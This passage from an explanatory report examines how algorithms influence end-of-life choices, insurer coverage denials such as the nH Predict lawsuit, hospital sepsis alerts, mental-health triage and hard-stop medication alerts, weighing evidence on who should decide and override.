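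Training on the patient's own words answers part of this objection. Some critics reply that software still cannot understand why a patient held her views. Earp and colleagues think it may not need to. It helps a family to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if they don't know why. They also compare the predictor with current practice, in which somebody already has to estimate an unconscious patient's wishes and relatives often do so badly.

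The reply is persuasive if a person makes the decision and uses the prediction as evidence. It is a weaker argument for letting the prediction determine treatment, because some patients would rather trust a relative. Earp and colleagues do not propose this; they want the predictor to be optional and human surrogates and clinicians to remain responsible. If the patient is known to have wanted a predictor, using it would be the default.

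They welcome the suggestion that the software draft an advance directive while a person is still well, so that she can correct and approve it. This would avoid much of the difficulty, because the document would record her own choice. People who never get round to writing a directive might be willing to edit one.

There is also a dispute about what the software should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to identify treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen otherwise. It should not, for example, rule out intravenous drugs merely because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse them. But the tests so far compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so they cannot show whether the software is right to depart from those answers when it detects an irrational fear. Families would have to trust somebody's judgment of which fears are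 irrational.

Families may also find it hard to reject a numerical prediction. Critics cited by Earp and colleagues worry that relatives who disagree with a prediction will feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families can decline to see the prediction, and that a disagreement may reveal that a surrogate is acting on money worries or personal needs. Treating disagreement as a sign of such motives would sometimes protect the patient, but it would also put a grieving son under suspicion because of software that might be wrong three times in ten.

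### Software that judges mental capacity

Everything above assumes that someone has correctly judged whether the patient can decide for herself. A patient with capacity comes first in the order of authority, and one without it depends on other people. Software that judged capacity would therefore determine whose wishes counted, even if it never recommended a treatment.

Philip Nitschke, a campaigner for assisted dying, wants software to judge whether a person has the mental capacity to choose to die. Assisted dying laws require this assessment, and a psychiatrist usually makes it. Nitschke invented the Sarco, a capsule in which a person can end their own life, as part of a 25-year campaign to "demedicalize death", in the words of the Center for Genetics and Society's *The messy morality of letting AI make life-and-death decisions* (2022). He would replace the psychiatrist with an on-screen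 character that talks with the person and then judges their capacity, according to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner, which drew on an interview he gave to Euronews. He evidently intends a finding of capacity to make the capsule usable for 24 hours, after which the person would have to retake the test. For now he hopes to run the software alongside psychiatric assessments.

He argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent. He says he has often seen different psychiatrists give different answers about the same patient, and that they bring their own prejudices to the assessment. He admits that he has not found a psychiatrist who likes his idea.

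Critics answer that the software would not be neutral either. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, told Euronews that people develop, test and use such systems, which typically rely on past data. She fears that software whose reasoning nobody can follow would reduce people's autonomy and entrench existing inequalities. Other experts warned that it might mistake a person's passing emotions for consent.

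Disagreement among psychiatrists shows that some of them are wrong, but not that software would be right. A program could give the same patient the same answer every time and be wrong every time, and a program trained on psychiatrists' past assessments would learn their errors too. Nitschke's evidence would equally support requiring two psychiatrists to agree.

Another assessor can correct a wrong finding that someone lacks capacity, but no one can correct a wrong finding of capacity after the person has died. Brendel, who was not discussing Nitschke's plan, noted that depression is common in some cancers and that people tend to change their minds about wanting to die once doctors treat their symptoms. She was doubtful about using large language models to assess capacity or to work out what someone would have wanted.

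### Keeping the decision with people

Brendel is more hopeful about prognosis. She thinks AI can help when a patient has no family and no directive, because the care team then needs the best possible picture of what lies ahead. But a survival chance below 5% is "not enough to tell us what we ought to do", she said. The same figure may mean something different for a healthy person who has been violently assaulted than for someone who has fought a chronic illness for years and says she has had a wonderful life. Asked whether people should always make such decisions, Brendel called "always" a strong word but found it hard to imagine giving away high-stakes decisions.

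*Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican note of January 2025, states that decisions about a patient's treatment, and the responsibility for them, must "always" remain with people and never pass to AI. Taken literally, this covers small treatment decisions as well as grave ones. For life support, the two positions lead to nearly the same rule, but neither determines who should decide when a doctor and the patient's daughter disagree.

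### A procedure for disagreement

The following procedure for resolving a disagreement among a model, a clinician and a surrogate combines proposals from the works above and fills the gaps by inference. It has not been tested.

1. The doctor checks whether the patient can decide for herself, notes anything she can still express, and looks for an advance directive. A valid directive that clearly covers the situation prevails over the model and the surrogate.
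2. Before either of them sees any output, the doctor writes down a prognosis, and the surrogate describes what the patient would want and why.
3. The doctor then looks at the model's prognosis and explains it to the surrogate. The surrogate chooses whether to see a prediction of the patient's wishes, unless the patient asked for one in advance. If the surrogate declines, the doctor does not see it either.
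4. The surrogate decides among the treatments that the doctor considers medically indicated. The model has no vote, and no score can start a withdrawal of treatment.
5. If a disagreement remains, the hospital follows the route in the table below.
6. Life-sustaining treatment continues until the disagreement ends, unless a valid directive refuses it.

Writing the views down first lets people check later whether the output changed them. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* advises doctors to ask the surrogate what the patient would have wanted, who she is, and how she relates to the people important to her, because each question tends to draw out a different kind of answer. It also warns that a doctor who presses for accuracy may seem to be testing whether the surrogate is trustworthy.

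Under step 3, the doctor may not argue from a prediction the family has refused to see, but families who want a prediction can still see one. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, told Stacey Kusterbeck of Relias Media that surrogates and doctors could give AI predictions some weight without following them blindly.

| Disagreement | Next step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model and doctor, about prognosis | A second opinion from a specialist who has not seen the score | The doctor gives the prognosis, and tells the surrogate about the disagreement |
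| Model and surrogate, about the patient's wishes | A search for the patient's own statements, and talks with others who knew her | The surrogate, unless there is strong evidence that the choice is not what the patient would want |
| Doctor and surrogate, about whether to treat | Ethics review, then an attempt to transfer the patient | Whoever local law names, such as a committee, an independent board or the surrogate |

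The last row follows the American Medical Association's process as Prince and colleagues describe it. If attempts to resolve the dispute fail, the next steps are review by an ethics committee, transfer to another institution and, only after those, ending treatment. Ethics review is also the right step if the doctor suspects that the surrogate is ignoring the patient's wishes, or if the patient has no surrogate.

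The hospital should record the AI's output and software version, who saw the output and when, what each person thought before and after seeing it, and who made the decision and why. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* (Oliveira, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) includes documentation, traceability and clear professional accountability in its guidance. That guidance was written for therapies such as exercise programmes, and the case for such records is stronger when the decision may end a life.

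Treatment continues in the meantime because withdrawing it is almost always irreversible. The panel behind *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* (prolonged seizures) included a patient representative. It agreed that most patients and surrogates would consider a long period of uncertainty far less bad than a wrong prediction that led to the death of someone who might have recovered reasonably well, but it also recognised that values vary greatly.

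Every extra day on a ventilator overrides the wishes of a patient who would have refused it, so someone has to set a date for the decision. In the pneumonia case, the doctor could ask for three days and write down which signs would count as improvement. If the daughter accepts this as what her mother would want, ventilation continues despite the 4% score. If the daughter says her mother would refuse even three days, and nothing contradicts her, the doctor may seek a quick second opinion on the prognosis and ask the daughter to reconsider. If the daughter's answer stays the same, the doctor should stop the ventilator and keep the patient comfortable.

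## When an insurer's algorithm ends care

A patient can lose care because her insurer stops paying, even when she, her surrogate and her doctor all agree that it should continue. In the invented case of the woman with the broken hip, the insurer stopped paying after the predicted 17 days, although her doctor wanted two more weeks.

### How utilization review works

Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary and will be paid for. Much of the dispute about software in these reviews concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes how its subsidiary naviHealth reviews nursing home stays:

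1. Before the patient enters the nursing home, naviHealth considers a request for prior authorization, which is approval in advance.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, checks whether the stay meets Medicare's criteria. Coordinators may approve a stay but may not deny it.
3. During the stay, the coordinator collects new records at intervals and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director.
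4. The medical director, a physician who works for naviHealth, decides whether Medicare's criteria still cover the patient. Only medical directors may deny.
5. If the answer is no, the nursing home gives the patient a notice that coverage is ending. Medicare requires at least two days' warning, and the patient can appeal.

Insurers can use software at any of these steps to summarize records, approve simple requests, predict how long a patient will stay or suggest when to review her case again. If a program predicts a 17-day stay and the coordinator therefore schedules a review for day 17, a person still makes the decision, but the program has influenced when the patient must justify staying.

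The insurer and the treating doctor also answer different questions, so a refusal to pay isn't always a mistake. Medicare pays for a nursing home only if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. Both may be right if two more weeks would help the woman walk but a therapist could treat her at home.

When an insurer refuses to pay for more nursing home care, the doctor's order still stands, and she is free to keep her patient there. But if the home charges $400 a day, two more weeks cost $5,600, and the family has about two days to decide whether to risk owing that sum if the appeal fails. Many families cannot take the risk, so the insurer's refusal in effect ends the care. The doctor can support the appeal, but she cannot make the insurer pay.

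### What the Lokken plaintiffs allege

In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota over naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes their account in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before, the plaintiffs say, the algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was finished. His family then paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

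According to the newsletter, nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

A 1% target could lead coordinators to treat a forecast as an instruction. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator would have had almost no room for her own judgment. If it applied to her average, she could have kept one patient longer than predicted only by sending another home early.

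### The company's reply

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. It says the tool estimates a patient's likely functional gains, length of stay, need for therapy, risk of returning to hospital and need for help after discharge, and shows where similar patients went when they left. According to the company, coordinators use this information to plan the discharge, for example by arranging care at home, and to help set review dates, though they remain responsible for the schedule. The company also says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool, and that coordinators stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023.

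A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's Optum division similarly called the tool a guide for providers, families and other caregivers and said the lawsuit had no merit, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that the company did not cover the services he received after its denial. It denies liability and argues, among other defences, that the claims fail to the extent that patients did not complete the appeals process in time.

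Parts of both accounts could be true. Suppose coordinators refer patients to a medical director around the predicted date because they fear missing a target, and the medical directors deny most of those cases without seeing the prediction. nH Predict would then have helped determine when patients lost their care, even though no medical director relied on it. To find out whether this happened, the court would need to know how closely referrals followed the predicted dates and how often medical directors approved more days.

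### Where the case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court still has to decide whether the company kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more care.

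The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the people who make recommendations about this care, which could help show whether the allegation about the 1% target is true. It does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

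The order also cites a 2024 report by US Senate investigators, who found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in July 2019. This supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and its software at the same time, so the increase cannot show how much the software contributed.

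No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on the merits and none allowing the plaintiffs to represent other patients as a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September then moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October, and another scheduling order followed on 18 September, so the class-status and trial-ready dates may have changed too.

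A lawsuit this slow cannot restore care to a dying patient. In 2026, the estates of two more plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull, replaced them in the case.

### What a reversal rate can show

The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that about 90% of those who did won. These figures don't establish the algorithm's error rate, although social media posts have described the second as a "90% error rate". At those rates, if UnitedHealth denied care to 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980 denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to almost 100%, if all were wrong.

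The 20 who appealed may not resemble the rest. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make 90% too high for the whole group. But people who are very ill or have no family to help may give up even when their cases are strong. A reversal can also happen because the doctor sent in a missing record, in which case the first reviewer may have judged correctly from the records she had.

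The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has published firmer figures on a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing home. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers 19 companies with 29.3 million members in June 2024, according to PALTmed (2026), which represents clinicians in long-term care. The companies denied 12% of requests. Patients or providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

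Of every 1,000 denials, then, 180 were appealed and the companies reversed 171. At least 17% of all denials were therefore unable to withstand an appeal, even if all 820 unchallenged denials would have been upheld. Insurers objected to the report, Connole (2026) noted in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) highlighted the report's figures on naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests. NaviHealth denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures concern admissions and do not measure nH Predict, which UnitedHealth maintains its coordinators had stopped using for admissions a year earlier. If so, reviewers made these often-reversed denials without the tool.

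### Cigna's one-second reviews

A doctor's signature on a denial does not guarantee that a doctor has reviewed it. Patients are suing Cigna, another large insurer, over a system called PxDx. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports their allegation that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

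At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each. Nobody can read a medical record that quickly, so if the reports are right, the doctors were approving the software's output without examining the patients' cases.

The software was probably not AI in the usual sense. PxDx compares the code for a procedure with the diagnoses Cigna will cover it for. Cigna has described this as simple sorting and denied that it involves AI. It has also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so patients receive a bill but do not lose care they were about to get. The plaintiffs now refer to an "automated tool", and in October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Cigna has until 23 December to oppose the request, under the court's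 *Minute Order* (2026).

A rule that mentioned only AI might therefore not cover Cigna's denials, the best-known example of nominal human review. Requiring only a doctor's approval would not have prevented them either, because Cigna's doctors did approve them.

### Who must decide, and what they must read

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, avoids the first problem by covering any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, avoids it by setting duties for the insurer's medical director that apply regardless of what advice the director receives. Medicare Advantage insurers have to follow federal rules, most of which took effect in 2024.

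| Rule | Who must decide | What it covers | What the review must consist of |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and her individual circumstances |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Denials | An individual review using independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |
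| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise | Full and partial denials, including ending care early; separate deadlines limit delay | Medicare's criteria, the patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and clinical notes |

Washington's SB 5395, as introduced in 2025, resembled California's law. It allowed only a licensed physician or other health professional to deny a request on medical grounds, and it barred insurers from using AI as the sole means of denying, delaying or changing care. The enacted wording may differ. Utah has also passed a related law, SB 319, and the table's three questions apply to it too.

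An insurer that banned automatic denials could still let software put a request at the back of a queue, and a patient with three weeks to live would lose as much from a two-week wait as from a refusal. California forbids software to cause such delays. Medicare instead sets time limits, which since January 2026 have been seven days for an ordinary prior authorization request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

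"Solely" is a weak word in rules of this kind. A medical director who glances at the chart after reading a program's recommendation has arguably not relied solely on the program, even if she would not have denied the request without it. California's list of what the reviewer must consider is stronger, because an inspector can check whether she opened the patient's record. But no law in the table sets a minimum time for a review or requires the insurer to record whether the reviewer ever disagrees with the software.

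In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance on tools like nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end her care on that prediction alone. It must reassess her condition first. Someone would have to check how well the woman with the broken hip was walking on day 17. If that person and a medical director agreed that she no longer met the criteria, the insurer could stop paying, even if her own doctor disagreed.

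Under these rules, a person at the insurer must make the decision. The insurer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation but does not have to follow it. An older provision of California law gives the treating doctor more power. When an insurer reviews care in progress, it may not stop that care until it has told the treating provider and the provider has agreed to a care plan that suits the patient. A legislature that wanted to protect the treating doctor's judgment could start from that provision.

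State laws also leave out many of the patients most at risk. Federal law overrides state rules on Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 does not protect Californians in those plans. Most of the claims in the Lokken case failed for the same reason. Federal law also prevents states from applying most of their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly.

The states' powers could shrink further. In November 2026, CMS published a roadmap that envisions a national standard replacing state-by-state regulation of clinical AI, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*. The roadmap is not binding, and its effect on laws about insurers would depend on what CMS counts as clinical AI.

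### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval in advance. That changed in January 2026 for some services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under a six-year trial called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model. Six private companies use AI to help review requests. The services include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The trial excludes emergencies and treatments where delay would put patients at substantial risk, so life support should fall outside it.

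CMS requires licensed clinicians to decide every recommendation not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. But the companies have a financial reason to deny requests. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that their pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this deters wrongful denials only if patients appeal. If patients appealed as often as they did in the inspector general's nursing home data, a company that wrongly denied 100 requests would risk its payment on 18 of them.

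The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial. Writing for the group, Lena Cohen (2026) presented about 1,000 pages of them in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* as evidence of widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm. The group campaigns on the issue, but some of the criticism comes from CMS itself, which sent letters to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reported similar problems in June.

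The Senate voted along party lines on 16 July 2026 against ending WISeR, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The trial was still running in November.

Researchers compared use of care in the pilot's six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels (HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026)). The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. They also could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring permission, since both began together. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians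 will tend to defer to the software, so the rule about licensed clinicians may protect patients less than it appears to.

### The insurers' case for automation

Morgan Stanley analysts estimate that insurers and providers in the United States spend $80 billion a year on administrative transactions, many of them still by phone and fax, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*. UnitedHealth argues that AI can lower these costs and speed up approvals. A patient waiting in hospital for a nursing home bed benefits if software approves the bed in a minute instead of three days.

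Some checking of doctors' decisions also protects patients and taxpayers, because a doctor who earns money from a treatment isn't a neutral judge of whether a patient needs it. Research by KFF, a health policy organisation, cited by Financial Express, found that Medicare's average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

Insurers can also argue that software applies the same criteria to everyone. Decisions do need to be more consistent. The 19 companies in the inspector general's report denied between 0.4% and 23% of nursing home requests, and differences between their patients seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the criteria can still be wrong, and denial rates could still vary between insurers because each would choose its own software and thresholds.

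Most of the gain in speed comes from approvals, which the rules above allow software to make. Having people make the denials would require relatively few doctors. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. If a doctor spent 15 minutes on each denial, that would take 800,000 hours a year, or about 400 full-time doctors for the whole industry. naviHealth alone employs about 122 medical directors.

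It is still unclear whether the new laws have reduced wrongful denials. No published study appears to have compared denials before and after California's law, and Arizona's is only months old. The inspector general's data come from June 2024, six months after Medicare's rules took effect. There are no comparable figures from before 2024, so the data cannot show whether the rules helped, but insurers were still reversing 95% of denials when someone appealed.

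## Alerts, protocols and blocks at the bedside

A hospital alert can change a patient's treatment within minutes, while an insurer's refusal takes days to reach her. The person who has to respond to the alert is often a nurse or a junior doctor with little say over the hospital's rules.

### The sepsis alert at UC Davis

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert had flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken his leukemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the article, Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol once the system flagged a patient, and that she needed a doctor's approval to depart from it and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although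 this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative for sepsis.

UC Davis described the rule differently, saying that it recommends but does not require steps such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert. It said that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care", and that a nurse who feels strongly that a step makes no sense for her patient should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician.

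Both accounts end with a call to a doctor, but they differ on whether the nurse needs the doctor's permission. A nurse who believes she needs it will act accordingly, whatever the hospital's policy is. A hospital that intends its protocol as advice therefore has to make sure the night staff know it is advice.

The alert may have been useful even though the test was negative. Leukemia weakens the immune system, so a missed infection could quickly kill such a patient, and a doctor might reasonably order many blood tests to catch one case of sepsis. Beebe objected mainly to acting without a reason: "I can't know why. I just have to do it."

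Better software could prevent some of these conflicts. An algorithm at UC San Diego monitors more than 150 variables per patient and sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). A team at Columbia University built a model, Concern, that uses nurses' worry as evidence. It tracks how often they check on a patient and counts notes such as "seems off". In early results, it gave warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods.

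### How common the problem is

National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Of these, 24% (about 250) said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Among that group, 17% (about 43) said they could override the algorithm, 34% (about 85) said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor to do so, and 31% (about 78) said they could not.

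The union has a stake in the result. National Nurses United's fact sheet *A.B. 2575* (2026) promotes a California bill that would affirm clinicians' ability to override AI and protect them from retaliation. Nurses with a grievance may also have been more willing to answer. The survey recorded what nurses believed, without checking whether the algorithm or the nurse was right. It is good evidence that some nurses feel bound by software, but it does not reliably show how many.

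Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses, by contrast, often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians also warned that people whose employers penalize them for overriding AI will come to rely on it more. A strict protocol may therefore create automation bias, which makes the nurse's check on the AI worthless.

### Kaiser's mental-health screening

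Software sometimes acts before any clinician can disagree. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) filed a complaint in July with California and federal regulators about Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats patients. Until 2023, the union says, licensed therapists in Northern California spent 10 to 15 minutes on the phone with each new patient who reported anxiety or depression. The therapists asked about self-harm and decided what care the patient needed. Many patients now answer fifteen multiple-choice questions online instead, and an algorithm recommends care based on their answers.

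The complaint describes four test runs over seven weeks, each with answers of a different severity. The recommendation arrived within seconds every time. Moderate scores for both depression and anxiety led to virtual therapy. The union objects that the scores have sharp cut-offs, so that a 9 on the standard depression questionnaire counts as mild and a 10 as moderate, though the two patients may hardly differ. None of the questions listed in the complaint asks about self-harm, but the opening page tells patients with such thoughts to call their local clinic.

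Kaiser replied that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity" and that licensed professionals make the clinical decisions, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026). Patients can also phone a live person. Kaiser had earlier written that a professional reviews the answers members give in its online visits and that members hear back within four hours. The test runs were so fast that it is very unlikely anyone reviewed those answers before the recommendation appeared, but someone could have done so afterwards.

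California's regulator is investigating and has not published any findings. The union was also negotiating a contract with Kaiser, and KQED reported that Kaiser had resisted promising not to replace therapists with AI. Both sides therefore had reasons beyond patient safety to argue about the tool.

If the union is right, a clinician's right to override would not help these patients much. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist on the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that she typically meets patients about two weeks after triage, and that more of them now arrive with severe symptoms. By then she can disagree with the algorithm, but the patient has already waited. Protecting these patients would require a rule on who must review their triage answers and how soon.

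### Four grades of force

A system's power over a clinician depends largely on what she must do to override it. Suppose a doctor orders a painkiller that could cause bleeding in a patient who takes a blood thinner.

| Grade of force | What happens | What the doctor must do to keep her order |
|---|---|---|
| Passive advice | A note appears beside the order | Nothing |
| Interruptive alert | A window covers the screen | Close it |
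| Alert that demands a reason | The window stays until she answers | Choose or type a reason |
| Hard stop | The system refuses the order | Get someone else's permission, if the system allows even that |

Hospitals also use measures that fall between a simple alert and a complete block. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes drug interaction alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that doctors needed a password to override. A pre-filled order form influences doctors without any alert. If the form already contains three days of opioids, a doctor who types nothing has accepted the software's choice.

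These terms are not standard. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, which could include an alert that demands a reason in the table above. A rule that banned "hard stops" would mean different things in different hospitals. A safer rule would name the act it bans, for instance by stating that no clinician can be required to get another person's permission to cancel a sepsis protocol.

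According to Beebe, the sepsis alert was also in effect a hard stop, because she needed a doctor's approval to depart from the protocol.

When doctors must give a reason for overriding an alert, the record can show that some overrides are postponements rather than rejections. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those overrides they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Those doctors had put the advice off, and their menu choices alone don't show whether they came back to it.

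### A randomized trial of a near-hard stop

In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomized trial of what they called a "nearly hard stop". Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. It concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The hospital's pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered the two drugs together, but some doctors kept ordering both.

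The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to the usual phone call or to a new block. The block prevented clinicians from ordering the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering a particular kind of pneumonia as the condition the antibiotic was meant to prevent. They used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

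The researchers counted it as success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (or orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

With the block, the share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. This large effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians facing the block were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds.

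The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. These were four of the 52 patients involved in alerts in this group. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays had caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months. The same board had at first been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to deny it to the comparison group.

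The trial did not establish whether the block did more good than harm. It measured orders rather than bleeding, and nobody reviewed the records of the patients who went on to take both drugs. The ten-minute limit may also have been unfair to the pharmacists, since a phone call made after twenty minutes would have counted as a failure even if it changed the doctor's mind.

The hospital went back to having pharmacists call. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A block with no exceptions would have stopped those orders too.

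### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Hospitals turn to hard stops because clinicians dismiss most weaker alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. In many of the studies, reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, checked patients' charts against published guidelines. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

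Those ranges are too wide to guide a rule, but the review's individual results are more useful. The table shows each study's override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that its reviewers judged appropriate. This assumes that the overrides they checked were typical.

| Type of alert | Overrides per 100 alerts | Judged right | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy, teaching hospital | 82 | 79 | 3 |
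| Dose, intensive care | 93 | 83 | 10 |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 97 | 85 | 12 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78 | 23 | 55 |

If the hospital in the second row turned its dose alerts into hard stops, it would prevent 10 wrong orders and block 83 right ones. The outpatient clinics in the last row would prevent 55 wrong orders and block 23 right ones, so a stronger alert is much easier to defend there. The two rows on kidney function show that a hospital cannot use another's figures. The share of overrides that were appropriate varied even more across studies of drug interaction alerts, from 0% to 95%.

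All five studies in the review that examined adverse drug effects linked inappropriate overrides to more of them. Clinicians can also handle the same type of alert well in one place and badly in another. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that allergy alerts were among those clinicians most often overrode inappropriately.

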